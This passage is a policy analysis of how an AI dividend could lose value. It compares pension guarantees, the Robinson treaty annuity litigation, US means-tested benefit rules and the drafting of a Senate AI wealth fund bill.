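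Rigid rules can also fail in a crisis. Illinois couldn't reduce its pension increases whatever happened to its budget, so it had to find the money elsewhere or leave the cost to later budgets. But even strict clauses can change when the people they protect agree. Arizona's constitution contains a similar pension guarantee, and in 2016 voters amended it, with the support of police and firefighters' unions, to replace an expensive formula for increases with one tied to prices. Recipients of an AI dividend have no union to negotiate for them, so the dividend would need an emergency clause that lets the legislature postpone part of an increase.

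A harder complaint to answer is that protected payments leave less money for everything else. In 2016 Brazil spent 13% of GDP on pensions, including those of civil servants, more than it spent on health and education together. In the same year it capped total federal spending, so growing pensions left less room for unprotected programmes such as Bolsa Família. The constitution may have protected poor pensioners partly at the expense of poor children. Protecting a share of output instead of an amount limits this problem, because the cost can't outgrow the economy, but recipients then lose money in a slump.

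Judges can't raise taxes, and they rule on one case at a time without seeing the rest of the budget. The German court accepts these limits and lets parliament set the amount unless the benefit is plainly too low. Italy's judges went further in 2015, and the government paid only a small part of what the ruling required. Courts seem to do best when they ask a government to justify its figures or to follow a formula legislators have already chosen.

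### Protecting an amount or a procedure

An entrenched clause can protect an amount, such as a payment that must keep up with prices, or a procedure, such as a duty to review the payment and publish reasons.

Legally fixed amounts are easier to enforce than procedures because a judge can check them with simple arithmetic. They also lock in mistakes, as the fixed 3% in Illinois does. A procedure leaves later governments free to adapt, but it can produce very little. The German ruling of 2010 forced the government to redo its whole calculation, which gained a single adult €5 a month. A procedure is also weak when a government can ignore it without consequences. The 1993 asylum law required the ministry to review the rates every year, but the ministry did not raise them once in 19 years.

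A duty to review works much better if the law also sets a default. If the formula amount takes effect every 1 January unless parliament votes for another one, the government saves no money when a minister misses the deadline. Germany's 2015 formula had no such default and depended on a ministry notice. The default should also include arrears, with inflation added.

Someone also has to be willing to sue. If the government skipped a 3% increase on a $1,000 dividend, each person would lose $30 in the first year, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. The law could let one person sue on behalf of everyone, or give the job to a public body such as Brazil's public defenders.

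It would be sensible to give the strongest legal protection to a modest payment and leave the rest to ordinary law. The constitution, or another form of entrenched law, could guarantee that the payment per person keeps its buying power over any three-year period. An ordinary law could then add a share of output and require published reasons for any change. The entrenched rule would stay simple and affordable, and legislators could fix a bad output formula without a referendum.

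### If the protected group loses political weight

The German case from 2012 is the best evidence that legal protection can work for people with no political weight. Asylum seekers couldn't vote and many Germans wanted fewer of them, but a court raised their income by half. That took 19 years, though, and parliament has since more than doubled the waiting period it had shortened after the ruling, while the court has approved the lower scale. The law gave asylum seekers a minimum that no government has openly removed, but keeping the payment above that minimum still depended on politics.

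It helped the foreigners that the right belongs to everyone. The judges had developed it two years earlier in a case about ordinary benefits, which millions of German citizens received, and could not easily make an exception for foreigners. Nestor, by contrast, was a deported former Communist claiming a right that the US Supreme Court didn't want to give any pensioner.

Brazil is weaker evidence on this point. Most recipients there were poor and badly organised, but they could vote, and voting is compulsory for most adults.

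A clause that protects the dividend is not secure if a government can take away the court's power to enforce it. In 2010 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay. Within weeks the governing party, which held two thirds of the seats in parliament, removed the court's power to review most tax and budget laws. A new constitution then kept the restriction in place for as long as public debt stayed above half of GDP. This did not stop voters from re-electing the party in 2014.

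If AI stripped most people of their political influence, a constitutional dividend would last only as long as those in power found it useful to obey judges. They might find it useful for quite a long time, because companies and investors also want courts that can make a government keep its promises. An AI dividend would be safer under a clause that also protected payments to bondholders or the pensions of soldiers and police, because a government that broke the clause would be breaking its promises to people it still needed.

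## A promised increase left unpaid: the Robinson treaty annuities

In 1850 the Anishinaabe, an Indigenous people of the upper Great Lakes, gave up a large territory in what is now Ontario. In return they got yearly payments that were supposed to grow if the land made money. The payment reached $4 a person in 1875 and was still $4 in February 2026 (all amounts in this section are in Canadian dollars). Canada's constitution has protected treaty rights since 1982, so this promise had one of the strongest forms of legal protection available.

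### What the treaties promised

William Robinson negotiated two treaties for the Crown (in Canada, the federal and provincial governments), one covering Lake Superior and the other Lake Huron. Morris's *The Robinson Treaties* includes his report. Two chiefs had asked for what the government had earned from selling mining sites, about £8,000 after expenses. Robinson offered either that sum with no annuity, or half of it plus about £1,000 a year. Most chiefs chose the annuity, though two held out for $10 a head, about six times what they got.

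Robinson had also considered promising to account for future land sales. He decided against it because it "would have entailed much trouble on the Government" and because people might have distrusted the accounts. Instead he added a clause about future increases, and he said it quieted most of the objections. He had told the chiefs that the land was barren and sterile.

Under the clause, as published in Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Treaty Texts*, the annuity "shall be augmented from time to time" if the territory ever produced enough for the government to raise it "without incurring loss". Nobody would get more than £1 ($4) a year, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order". The treaty had a much more precise rule for reductions, under which the annuity would shrink in proportion if the population fell below two thirds of its 1850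 level.

The Superior treaty provided £500 a year for 1,240 people, or about $1.60 each. Because the total was fixed, each person's payment shrank as more people claimed a share, and by the 1870s it was down to 96 cents. Parliament then added $14,000 a year to bring everyone up to $4, which implies about 4,600 recipients under the two treaties, up from 2,662 in 1850.

### Why the payment stayed at $4

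The Crown never worked out how much the land was earning after costs. The federal government paid the annuities, while Ontario collected nearly all the revenue from mining, forestry, hydroelectric power and land sales. Ontario's accounts did not show how much of that revenue came from the treaty territories. In the 1890s the two governments went to arbitration over who owed the increase to $4, and the arbitrators decided that Ontario did because it owned the land. The courts ruled against that decision in 1895 and 1897. By then the prevailing view was that the annuity could never exceed $4.

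The Anishinaabe had little bargaining power to change this. Until 1960, most First Nations people (a term for many of Canada's Indigenous peoples) could vote in federal elections only if they gave up their legal status as Indians. From 1927 to 1951, federal law also barred them from raising money to pursue a claim without official permission.

Canadian prices in 2024 were about 27 times as high as in 1914, so $4 lost over 96% of its buying power in that period alone. But even if the payment had risen with prices since 1914, it would be only a little over $100 a year. The Anishinaabe lost far more from the unpaid share of the land's revenue than from inflation.

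### The claims and the Huron settlement

First Nations on Lake Superior sued in 2001, and those on Lake Huron in 2014. Justice Patricia Hennessy tried the cases together and ruled that when the land's revenue allowed it, the Crown had to raise the annuities enough to give the Anishinaabe a "fair share". She held that the $4 limit applied to payments to individuals and did not cap the collective payment, according to Barriston Law. She also rejected Ontario's defences that the Crown was immune and that the claims were too old. In 2021 Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the duty to increase the annuities but not the "fair share" requirement.

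The Huron First Nations settled their claim for past losses before the Supreme Court of Canada heard Ontario's appeal. In June 2023 the federal government and Ontario each agreed to pay $5 billion. After the Supreme Court ruled, the group that had run the Huron case said its leaders had been wise to settle while the result was uncertain, according to SooToday's *Supreme Court allows part of Ontario's appeal in treaty annuities case*.

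Dividing the money caused further problems. A court cut the legal team's fee from $255 million to $40 million, and the lawyers appealed (Singh, 2026, *Legal team appeals ruling slashing $255M contingency fee to $40M*). The settlement included a separate fund for some of the people who were entitled under the treaty but were no longer on the membership list of any of its 21 First Nations (St.Pierre, 2026, *Robinson Huron Treaty fund set for one percent*).

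### What the Supreme Court decided

On 26 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Crown had broken both treaties. By then the federal government and Ontario had admitted the breach, and they disagreed with the First Nations mainly about what the clause required. The court considered four possible readings, according to Mondaq's *A Return to the Council Fire*. It concluded that the Crown had to raise the annuity to $4 once it could do so without loss, as it did in 1875. Increases above $4 are at the Crown's discretion, but it must check from time to time whether it can afford one and, if it can, decide whether to grant it and how large it should be.

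The court rejected Ontario's argument that the Crown only had to consider an increase, as OKT Law's *Supreme Court of Canada releases its decision* (2024) explains. The court relied on the "honour of the Crown", a constitutional principle that requires governments to deal honourably with Indigenous peoples, which includes carrying out treaty promises diligently. But it held that the clause did not promise any particular sum or, strictly speaking, a fair share. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2024) adds that the Crown had no fiduciary duty here, so it did not have to put the Anishinaabe's interests first when deciding on increases.

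A declaration that the Crown had broken the treaties would not have been enough after such a long breach, so the court ordered a remedy for the Superior First Nations, who had not settled. The Crown had to negotiate with them. If they reached no agreement within six months, the Crown had to set the amount it owed for the past and justify it. The First Nations could then ask the trial court to review the amount, though that court had to give the Crown some deference.

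This left a lot of power with the party that had broken the promise. The judges themselves wrote that the Crown had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'" (quoted in ABlawg, 2024). They set no dates for future reviews of the annuity, saying only that the frequency of reviews must be honourable.

### The $3.6 billion payment

The talks failed. In December 2024 the two governments offered a total of $3 billion, and in early January the First Nations asked for $35.7 billion. On 27 January 2025, six months and a day after the judgment, the Crown set the amount at $3.6 billion. That is about $221,000 for each of the 16,259 people in the 12 First Nations, almost the same per person as the Huron settlement.

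The First Nations challenged the amount, and Justice Hennessy of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice upheld it in *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026). The two governments had reached the same total by very different methods.

| | Net revenue from the land since 1850, with interest | Share for the First Nations | Added amounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $11.2 billion | 27% | $0.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
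| Ontario | $2.7 billion | 100% | $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion |
| First Nations | up to $56.9 billion | 50% | 25% of other profits from the land's resources | $20.1 to $46.9 billion |

Hennessy called the match with the Huron settlement an "implausible coincidence" unless the governments had decided beforehand to treat it as a ceiling. She criticised them for refusing to say during the talks whether that settlement mattered to them, and for giving their negotiators too little authority to bargain properly. She rejected Ontario's method of counting costs, but found that, on the federal government's reasoning, $3.6 billion fell within "a range of honourable results", which was all the Supreme Court had required.

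In *Justice Hennessy's Recent Court Decision February 27, 2026* (Jacobs, 2026), the chief of one of the First Nations told members that the court had not increased the amount and that the council was considering its next steps.

### The annuity after the judgment

None of this money changed the yearly payment. In September 2025 the federal government was still paying $4 and was working with Ontario and the First Nations on a process for updating it, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). The 2025 hearings covered whether to raise the payment above $4, according to Whitesand First Nation's *Robinson-Superior Treaty of 1850 Annuity Augmentation Claim*, but Hennessy's ruling set no new amount. She held that both governments must carry out the promise and left them to work out who would pay in future, a question they first took to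 arbitration in the 1890s.

The Supreme Court's interpretation also applies only to these two treaties. In July 2026 the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation in Alberta sued over its annuity of $5, which has not changed since 1899 (Farrell (2026), in *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity*). Its treaty has no clause promising increases, but Chief Allan Adam argues that the people who signed it expected the payment to keep its value.

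### What a drafter can learn from the clause

The promised increase depended on what the land earned after costs, but the treaty did not specify who had to work that out or when. If an AI dividend is supposed to rise "when revenue allows", the law has to specify who calculates the revenue, by what date, and where they publish it. Otherwise a government can leave a due increase unpaid for decades without ever refusing it.

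The phrase "without incurring loss" also left open which costs to subtract. Ontario told the court in 2023 that the Superior territory had lost $4.2 billion since 1850, counting interest. After its experts were cross-examined, it changed this to a gain of $2.7 billion. It had counted part of the spending on railways and settler roads, and the full cost of fighting forest fires, which also protected towns. A government could reduce an AI dividend in the same way by charging data centres, power lines or research grants against the revenue. A dividend set as a share of gross revenue or total output would leave much less to argue about.

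The clause also tied the payment to one source of income, which later shrank as a share of government revenue. Direct revenue from mining, forestry, land and water fell from 30% of Ontario's total revenue in 1913 to under 1% in 2020, partly because the economy diversified and partly because governments began taxing incomes, including those of resource companies. The First Nations wanted those taxes counted. The federal government left them out, while Ontario added a rough 25% to account for them. If a law tied an AI dividend to a token tax and a later government taxed AI companies' profits instead, recipients could lose their share without anyone repealing the law.

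Missing accounts hurt the people who were owed money. Experts had to estimate the territory's share from province-wide figures, which became less detailed after 1945. Hennessy blamed the Crown for every gap in the data, but the gaps still helped the governments defend a low figure. A dividend law could protect recipients from missing accounts by setting a default increase. If the government hasn't published its accounts by the deadline, that year's payment would rise with output per head, or by an independent body's estimate if that is higher.

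The Crown went nearly 150 years without using its discretion, then set an amount within days of the six-month deadline. The deadline worked because the Crown had to act even if the talks failed. But the deadline did not make the amount generous. A law that leaves any discretion over increases should therefore set both a deadline and a minimum increase, such as the rise in prices.

The remedy came too late for most of the people who had gone without. Chief Duncan Michano testified that his community had no electricity or running water when he was a child, while a town a short walk away had both. The delay also magnified the effect of the interest rate. A dollar owed in 1925 grows to about $175 by 2025 at 5.3% a year, the rate used in the federal government's estimate, and to about $1,046 at 7.2%, the highest rate the First Nations proposed. That difference explains much of the gap between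 $11.2 billion and $56.9 billion. A law can avoid this dispute by setting the interest rate on late payments in advance. Hennessy did something similar for six First Nations that haven't joined the treaty. Their shares, 37% of the total, are set aside, and she ordered interest on that money from January 2025 so that inflation wouldn't erode it while they negotiated.

### Where the comparison fails

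Because the Anishinaabe gave up land for their annuity, the courts treated it as a constitutional obligation and ordered compensation even though the treaties named no sum above $4. People receiving an AI dividend would have given up nothing for it, and no principle like the honour of the Crown would apply to them. If a legislature promised to raise their payment when it could afford to and then didn't, they might have no claim. Judges would be less willing to fill gaps in the wording of an AI dividend, so it needs to be clearer than the treaties were.

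In other ways AI dividend recipients would be much better placed. The treaties covered fewer than 3,000 people in 1850, and most of their descendants could not vote for over a century. A universal payment would start with the support of most voters. Governments also already publish figures for output and tax revenue every year.

Replacing discretion with a formula also suits a mass payment better than it suits a treaty. The Anishinaabe see the annuity as part of a relationship between nations that both sides are supposed to renew by meeting and talking, and the Supreme Court sent the parties back to negotiate partly for that reason. A formula could have raised the annuity regularly after 1875, but it would not have replaced those meetings. Hundreds of millions of dividend recipients could not negotiate with their government in that way, so they would depend much more on the formula.

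## Losses that continue after the rate is indexed

Supplemental Security Income (SSI), the American aid for poor people who are old or disabled, rises with prices, and its maximum payment for one person will reach $1,029 a month in January 2027, according to the Social Security Administration's *SSI amounts for 2027*. But recipients lose the whole payment if they have more than $2,000 in savings, a limit that hasn't changed since 1989. Even a well-indexed AI dividend could fail some people in a similar way, if its own law contains fixed amounts or if other programmes cut their aid when the dividend arrives.

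### Savings and income limits that stay fixed

Congress set SSI's savings limit at $1,500 in 1972 and raised it to $2,000 in steps between 1985 and 1989. If the limit had followed prices from the start, it would have been $9,929 in 2023, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Case for Updating SSI Asset Limits*. The limit equalled more than five months of the maximum payment in 1989 and will equal less than two months in 2027.

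An SSI recipient who goes even slightly over the asset limit is owed nothing for that month. The agency often notices months later and demands the money back. It suspends payments to an average of about 70,000 people a year for this reason, and about 40,000 stay over the limit for 12 months and have to reapply. In most states SSI recipients also get Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so people whose payments are suspended may lose their health coverage too. Those suspended are a small share of the roughly 7.5 million recipients, more than two thirds of whom have no savings. Most of those without savings are probably too poor to save, but the limit also discourages them from saving.

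SSI's income rules have the same problem. The agency ignores the first $20 a month of most income other than wages, then cuts SSI by a dollar for each additional dollar. The $20 was about 14% of the maximum payment when SSI began in 1974, and it will be under 2% in 2027. A version of the SSI Restoration Act, a bill that is before Congress again, would have raised it to $150, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *How to Reduce Poverty Among SSI Recipients*.

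The remedy is to index every amount in the law, most simply by defining each one as a multiple of the payment. Kansas recently set one of its Medicaid income limits equal to the maximum SSI payment, and the limit will rise with it every year (Burns, Sachar and Watts 2026, *Medicaid Eligibility Levels for Older Adults and People with Disabilities (Non-MAGI)*).

The argument against indexing is that fixed limits save money, but indexing savings limits has a modest cost. The Social Security Administration (2026) estimates that raising SSI's savings limit to $10,000 for one person and $20,000 for a couple, and indexing both, would cost $8.9 billion through 2034 if the change began in 2027, or a little over $1 billion a year. Updating the income rules would cost more. The full Restoration Act would cost roughly $61 billion a year, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Estimating the Cost and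 Impacts of the SSI Restoration Act*, though that includes raising the SSI payment itself to the poverty line.

A new AI dividend law would have no past inflation losses to make up, so indexing its limits would cost nothing in the first year. Legislators still need reminding to index limits. In 2025 Congress set a $1 million cap, starting in 2028, on the home equity that people on Medicaid long-term care can have, and the cap will not rise with prices.

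### Tax thresholds fixed since 1983

Single Americans may owe income tax on their Social Security benefits once their other income plus half of their benefits passes $25,000, and married couples once it passes $32,000. Congress set these thresholds in 1983, and they don't rise with prices. Neither do the higher thresholds it added in 1993, $34,000 for single people and $44,000 for couples, above which up to 85% of benefits can be taxable instead of 50%.

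Suppose a single pensioner gets $20,000 a year in benefits and $14,000 from other sources. Her income for this test is $24,000, so none of her benefits are taxable. If prices, her benefits and her other income all rise by 3% a year for 20 years, her income before tax buys the same amount as it did at the start. But her income for the test rises to about $43,300, and about $12,400 of her benefits become taxable. How much tax she pays on that depends on her deductions, which do rise with prices.

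About 48% of Social Security recipients will pay tax on their benefits in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefit Taxation Highlights* (2026). The tax took 2.2% of all benefits in 1994 and 6.2% in 2025. Congress deliberately left the income thresholds fixed so that everyone's benefits would eventually become taxable. The loss is therefore a planned cut rather than pure erosion, but most of the people who now pay the tax were decades from retirement when Congress planned it.

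The tax has mostly fallen on better-off pensioners. CBPP found that recipients in the bottom two fifths by income, with less than $63,300, owe on average 1% of their benefits or less. It opposes abolishing the tax, partly for this reason and partly because the revenue helps fund Social Security and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, which together received almost $99 billion from it in 2025. Exempting all benefits would cost about $1.4 trillion over ten years, according to a Tax Foundation estimate in Thomson Reuters' *Unpacking Social Security Benefits Taxes*.

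Indexing the thresholds would be much cheaper, because the government would keep today's revenue and give up only part of its growth. That growth is still large. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *New Approaches to Social Security Benefit Taxation* reports that the tax raised 0.32% of GDP in 2025 and should raise 0.66% by 2100. An AI dividend law could more easily index its thresholds from the first year, before any budget depends on the extra money. Taxing the dividend is reasonable, since it recovers more from people with high incomes.

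A taxable dividend could also make more of a pensioner's Social Security taxable. Above the second threshold, each extra dollar of other income makes another 85 cents of benefits taxable, until 85% of the benefits are taxable. At a 12% tax rate, a $1,000 dividend would cost a pensioner in this range $222 in tax instead of $120.

### Nursing-home charges that absorb the increase

Medicaid pays for most long stays in American nursing homes. In return, residents must put nearly all their income towards the cost, keeping only a small personal needs allowance for clothes, haircuts, phone bills and anything else the home doesn't provide (Consumer Voice, *What is Personal Needs Allowance?*, 2025). The federal minimum allowance was $25 a month in 1974 and has been $30 since 1988 (Medicaid Planning Assistance, *How Much Monthly Income Can be Kept*). If the $30 had risen with prices, it would now be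 about $85.

States can set higher allowances, and most do. The median was $70 in 2026, and 13 states had recently raised theirs, including Washington, which went from $42 to $109. But a resident in the median state with a Social Security pension of $2,000 a month will get a $72 increase in January 2027 and keep none of it unless the state also raises the allowance. Medicaid will pay $72 less for her care. Residents who rely on SSI don't get an increase at all. In 2024 SSI paid up to $943 a month to someone living at home and $30 to someone in a medical institution, according to a chart from Iowa HHS, the state's health department.

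These charges are defensible for pensions, because a pension is meant to cover living costs and Medicaid is already paying for the resident's room and meals. The argument is weaker for an AI dividend intended to give everyone a share of what AI produces. A clause could bar nursing homes and Medicaid from charging against the dividend. Medicaid covers roughly 750,000 nursing-home residents, so letting each of them keep $1,000 would cost public budgets about $750 million a year, or around 0.2% of the cost of paying $1,000 to every American.

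The clause would also have to exempt dividend payments that people save. Most states limit people on Medicaid long-term care to $2,000 in assets, so a resident who saved two or three payments could lose her coverage.

Barring every kind of charge on the dividend would go too far, because without an exception for child support, parents could keep money that a court had awarded to their children. Alaska lets creditors take up to half of a person's dividend, and the state can take all of it for unpaid child support.

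### How other aid fell in Alaska and in the pilots

Alaska's agencies must ignore the Permanent Fund dividend when they decide who qualifies for help, unless federal law requires them to count it, which it often does (Alaska Statutes, *Eligibility for public assistance*, 2024). Alaska's public housing agency counts the dividend as household income (Alaska Housing Finance Corporation, *Annual Income Determination*, 2026). SSI counts the full dividend as income in the month it arrives, even if creditors have taken part of it, and counts whatever is left after that month as savings.

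Alaska softens the dividend's effect on SSI recipients by repaying the federal government for up to four months of benefits that the dividend made them ineligible for. The Social Security Administration's *Alaska Permanent Fund Dividends (AK PFD)*, a manual for its staff, gives the example of James, who got $1,022 in October 2017 and left it in the bank until March, which put him over SSI's $2,000 asset limit. Alaska covered October to January, but James had to repay his SSI for February and March. If he was getting the 2018 maximum of $750 a month, he owed $1,500, more than the dividend.

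Food aid has a savings test too. Alaska officials refused it to a mother because of accounts where she kept her two teenage sons' dividends. The judge in the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings' *In the Matter of M. K* decided that the money didn't count, because withdrawing it would probably have broken the court orders under which she had opened the accounts. A parent who had saved the dividends without a court order would not have had that defence.

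Organisers of American basic income pilots worked hard to prevent such losses. In one pilot, the research group OpenResearch arranged payments of $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people in Illinois and Texas. According to *Making Every Dollar Count* (Drew, 2024), its researchers expected at least half of the recipients to be at risk of losing other aid. They found no way to protect SSI, so they excluded households that received it, along with those in subsidised housing. For most other aid, a 2019 Illinois law required state agencies to ignore money from pilots like this one, as far as federal law allowed.

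Chicago's pilot, which paid 5,006 families $500 a month for a year, was harder to protect from benefit cuts because most of the money was public. Federal rules stop states from ignoring "regular payments from a government source" when they calculate food aid. The city avoided this restriction by adding private donations. It also persuaded the Social Security Administration to exempt the money from SSI's limits as pandemic disaster relief, a month before the first payments went out.

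A permanent, government-funded dividend could use neither route, so Congress would have to write the exemptions itself. The pilots also can't show what a dividend would do without exemptions. Landry's *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* (2024) notes that they all tested cash on top of existing aid and offer little evidence on how a permanent programme would fit with that aid.

### A $1,000 dividend for someone on SSI

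If Congress does not exempt AI dividends, a woman whose only income is the maximum SSI payment would keep $240 a year from a $1,000 annual dividend that starts in 2027. She would receive the dividend in monthly payments of $83.33. The Social Security Administration would ignore $20 of each payment and take the other $63.33 off her SSI, which would reduce it by $760 over the year.

If she also had a pension of $100 a month, the pension would use up the $20 exclusion, and she would keep nothing. A married couple on SSI gets only one $20 exclusion between them (Social Security Administration, *$20 Per Month General Income Exclusion*, 2023), so together they would keep $240 of their $2,000.

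Paying the dividend once a year would make things worse for her, because the $20 exclusion would apply only once. She might also benefit from a rule that ignores the first $60 of infrequent income in each quarter (Social Security Administration's *Overview of Unearned Income Exclusions* (2010)), which would leave her with $80.

She may not even keep all of the $240. For each extra dollar of income, public housing rent typically rises by about 30 cents and food aid typically falls by about 30 cents. If she received both kinds of help, she would keep less than $100.

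Indexing the dividend doesn't help her. If it rises by 3% a year, it reaches $1,806 after 20 years, but she still keeps only $240 because her SSI falls by the full amount of each increase. That $240 buys what $133 did at the start. If she received the dividend once a year, the payment alone would exceed the $2,000 savings limit by year 24.

The remedy is to exempt the dividend from all means tests, both as income and as savings. Not counting a $1,000 dividend against SSI would cost the government roughly $6 billion to $7.5 billion a year, or about 2% of the cost of the dividend. Exempting it from food aid and housing rules would add to that. Some people also object on principle. When Illinois debated its law, the leading Republican on the state senate's human services committee thought it "unfair" that families could get cash and benefits at once.

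That objection is weak when the dividend is $1,000 a year, but it becomes stronger as the dividend grows. If everyone received $15,000, few people would think that SSI should ignore it. The law could, for example, fully exempt a dividend of up to 1% of output per head and let other programmes count half of anything above that. An exempt amount fixed in dollars would lose value over time, as the $20 has.

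### Publishing what each group keeps

A legislature can check for all of these losses by calculating the net gain, which is the dividend minus any tax on it, any charges against it and any reduction in other aid. The table shows the net gain from a taxable $1,000 dividend under current federal rules, with no exemptions and before state taxes.

| Recipient | What reduces the dividend | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
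| Nursing-home resident on Medicaid | Charges for care | $0 |
| Person on SSI with no other income, paid monthly | Lower SSI | $240 |
| Pensioner in the 12% tax bracket, above the second Social Security threshold | Tax on the dividend and on more of the pension | $778 |
| Worker in the 22% tax bracket | Income tax | $780 |
| High earner in the 37% tax bracket | Income tax | $630 |

The two poorest people keep the least. The person on SSI loses 76% of her dividend, about twice the top federal income tax rate. Official figures on the size of the dividend would list all five as receiving $1,000.

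A yearly report on the net gain by income group would show this, as long as it listed people on means-tested aid separately. Otherwise the average for the poorest tenth would mix people who keep the whole dividend with people who keep almost none. Good figures would be expensive because officials would have to link tax, benefit and Medicaid records, which also raises privacy concerns. Surveys would be cheaper, but people tend to under-report the benefits they receive. Either method would cost very little compared with a dividend of $340 billion a year.

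The net gain can also leave out cuts that officials make without a formula. A legislature might freeze housing aid for several years because everyone now has a dividend, and the calculation would not count the freeze as an offset. The report should therefore also give each group's total inflation-adjusted income from all public payments since the year before the dividend began.

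## Checking a draft AI dividend clause by clause

Payments often lose value because of something the law leaves out, so readers of a draft have to look for missing clauses as well as bad ones. The table lists ten things to check, with examples of worrying wording.

| What to check | Question to ask | Wording that signals trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | Does the law state an amount or a formula, in the prices of a named year? | "Up to $1,000", or a figure that appears only in the press release |
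| Index | Which published series raises the payment, and which months does it compare? | "The Secretary may adjust the amount as appropriate" |
| Floor and catch-up | What happens if the index falls, or if the government underpays? | "Suspended for one year", with nothing about the year after |
| Source of money | Does the source produce cash every year, and will it grow with the payment? | "Excess profits", "net of costs" |
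| Appropriation | Does this law release the money, or must another one do it? | "Authorized to be appropriated", "subject to available funds" |
| Eligibility | Who qualifies, and does each payment shrink if more people do? | "The people", or a fixed total to share out |
| Other benefits | Do other programmes count the payment as income or savings? | "To the extent permitted by law", or no mention |
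| Legal form | What majority can change each part? | "Guarantees", in an ordinary statute |
| Who can sue | Can recipients get a court to order payment, with arrears? | "The Secretary's decision is final" |
| Review and publication | Who reports what the payment is worth, and what happens if they don't? | "From time to time" |

Strong wording alone is little evidence that a dividend is secure. Under Alaska's dividend law, the state "shall transfer" the money, but the governor could still veto half of it.

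### What S. 4825 would pay

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robots. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give the government half of its stock. A fund under a seven-member commission would hold the shares.

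Sanders argues that AI companies trained their models on what everyone else created and owe the public something for it, according to Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026). He also wants the government to have money for payments or public services, and voting shares so that it can influence the companies. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans supported the transfer of shares, according to Schena's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026).

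The bill contains no starting amount. The $1,000 comes from the sponsor's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which gives the fund's value as $7 trillion. Section 9512(d) of the bill sets the yearly payout at 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 each for 340 million people.

That assumes people receive all of it in cash. The bill also lists health care, education, housing and a healthy environment as uses for the same money, without fixing a share for any of them. If Congress spent half on services, the payment would fall to about $515. In Alaska, only about a sixth of the money shared between the dividend and public services goes to the dividend.

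The payment would follow share prices, not consumer prices or output. The bill averages the fund's month-end values over one fiscal year, whereas Alaska averages over five years. If the shares lost a quarter of their value halfway through a year and stayed at that level, the payment would fall from $1,029 to $901 that year and to $772 the next. The bill sets no minimum payment. According to the summary, the companies would bear any losses, "not the federal government", but recipients would bear them too, through smaller payments.

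The formula has two more problems. The average for a fiscal year isn't known until the year ends on 30 September, so Congress would have to vote on an estimate, and the bill has no rule for correcting that estimate. For companies without a market price, the Treasury Secretary may use the latest transaction, an appraisal or another "reasonable" method. An official could therefore change the payment by changing the method. The bill makes one careful yearly adjustment, but only to the amount of computing power that brings an AI model under the tax.

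### Where the cash would come from

Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the dividends companies pay their shareholders, and acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would own half of each company, and the other shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

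Fast-growing technology companies tend to pay 1% of their value or less in dividends. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person. Many companies return cash by buying back their own shares instead. A fund that kept its shares would get no cash from a buyback, though it would own a larger part of the company.

Selling shares would raise the rest, but section 9512(d)(3) says that no distribution "shall require the sale" of the fund's holdings. The text is narrower than the ban on selling that Roll Call describes. It seems to let the commission sell if it chooses, but Congress couldn't make it sell shares to fund payments. LPE Project, which supports taxing AI companies in shares, argues that a stake this large could be sold regularly without weakening the public's influence, but that would work for only a few years. If companies paid 1% and the fund sold 4% of its shares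 each year to make up the difference, the public's stake would fall from half to about a third in ten years.

The commission could press companies to pay more, but half of the votes is only enough to block a decision, not to pass one. The bill also directs the fund's board representatives to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but it doesn't include paying the public among these goals.

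The bill protects the fund's stake much better than it protects the payment. Whenever a company issues new shares, including to employees, it must issue matching shares to the government. New AI companies owe half their stock once they pass $200 million in sales, so the fund wouldn't hold only the companies leading in 2026. That threshold doesn't rise with inflation, which helps recipients here because more companies will pass it over time.

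### Who could claim the money

All of this depends on a further vote in Congress. Under section 9512(b), the companies' shares and income are "hereby transferred" to the fund, which happens automatically. Payments out of the fund are only "authorized to be appropriated". That permits Congress to spend the money, but people get nothing until a separate law releases it "in such manner as Congress may provide". Appropriations bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate and can be vetoed. The summary nevertheless says that the act would "guarantee" that everyone benefits and that the fund "will distribute" 5%.

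If Congress released only 3%, the rest would stay in the fund and nobody would be owed the difference. Changing "authorized to be appropriated" to "hereby appropriated" would fix most of this. The US Constitution requires an appropriation by law but allows a permanent one, such as Social Security's, so Congress could make this change without the constitutional amendment that Alaska would need.

The bill doesn't make clear who would qualify. It refers to payments to "the American people" and to a decent living standard for everyone "in the United States". The first phrase could mean only citizens, while the second covers all residents. Leaving out the more than 20 million residents who aren't citizens would raise everyone else's payment by about 7%. Since the total is a share of the fund, each payment would shrink as the population grew.

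The bill has no rule about other benefits, so a person living on SSI would keep about $240 of a $1,000 annual dividend paid in monthly installments. Any later Congress could repeal the bill like an ordinary statute. The government, not individuals, would own the shares, and recipients would have nothing to sue for until Congress appropriated the money. The bill also bars legal challenges to board members for advancing its five goals at the expense of a company's finances, although the dividend would depend on those finances.

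The draft does better on publication. The commission must publish its votes at least every quarter and report each year on what its board members did. General trust-fund law would already require the Treasury to report each year on the fund's finances. But nobody would have to report the payment's buying power, its share of average income, or how much of it different people kept.

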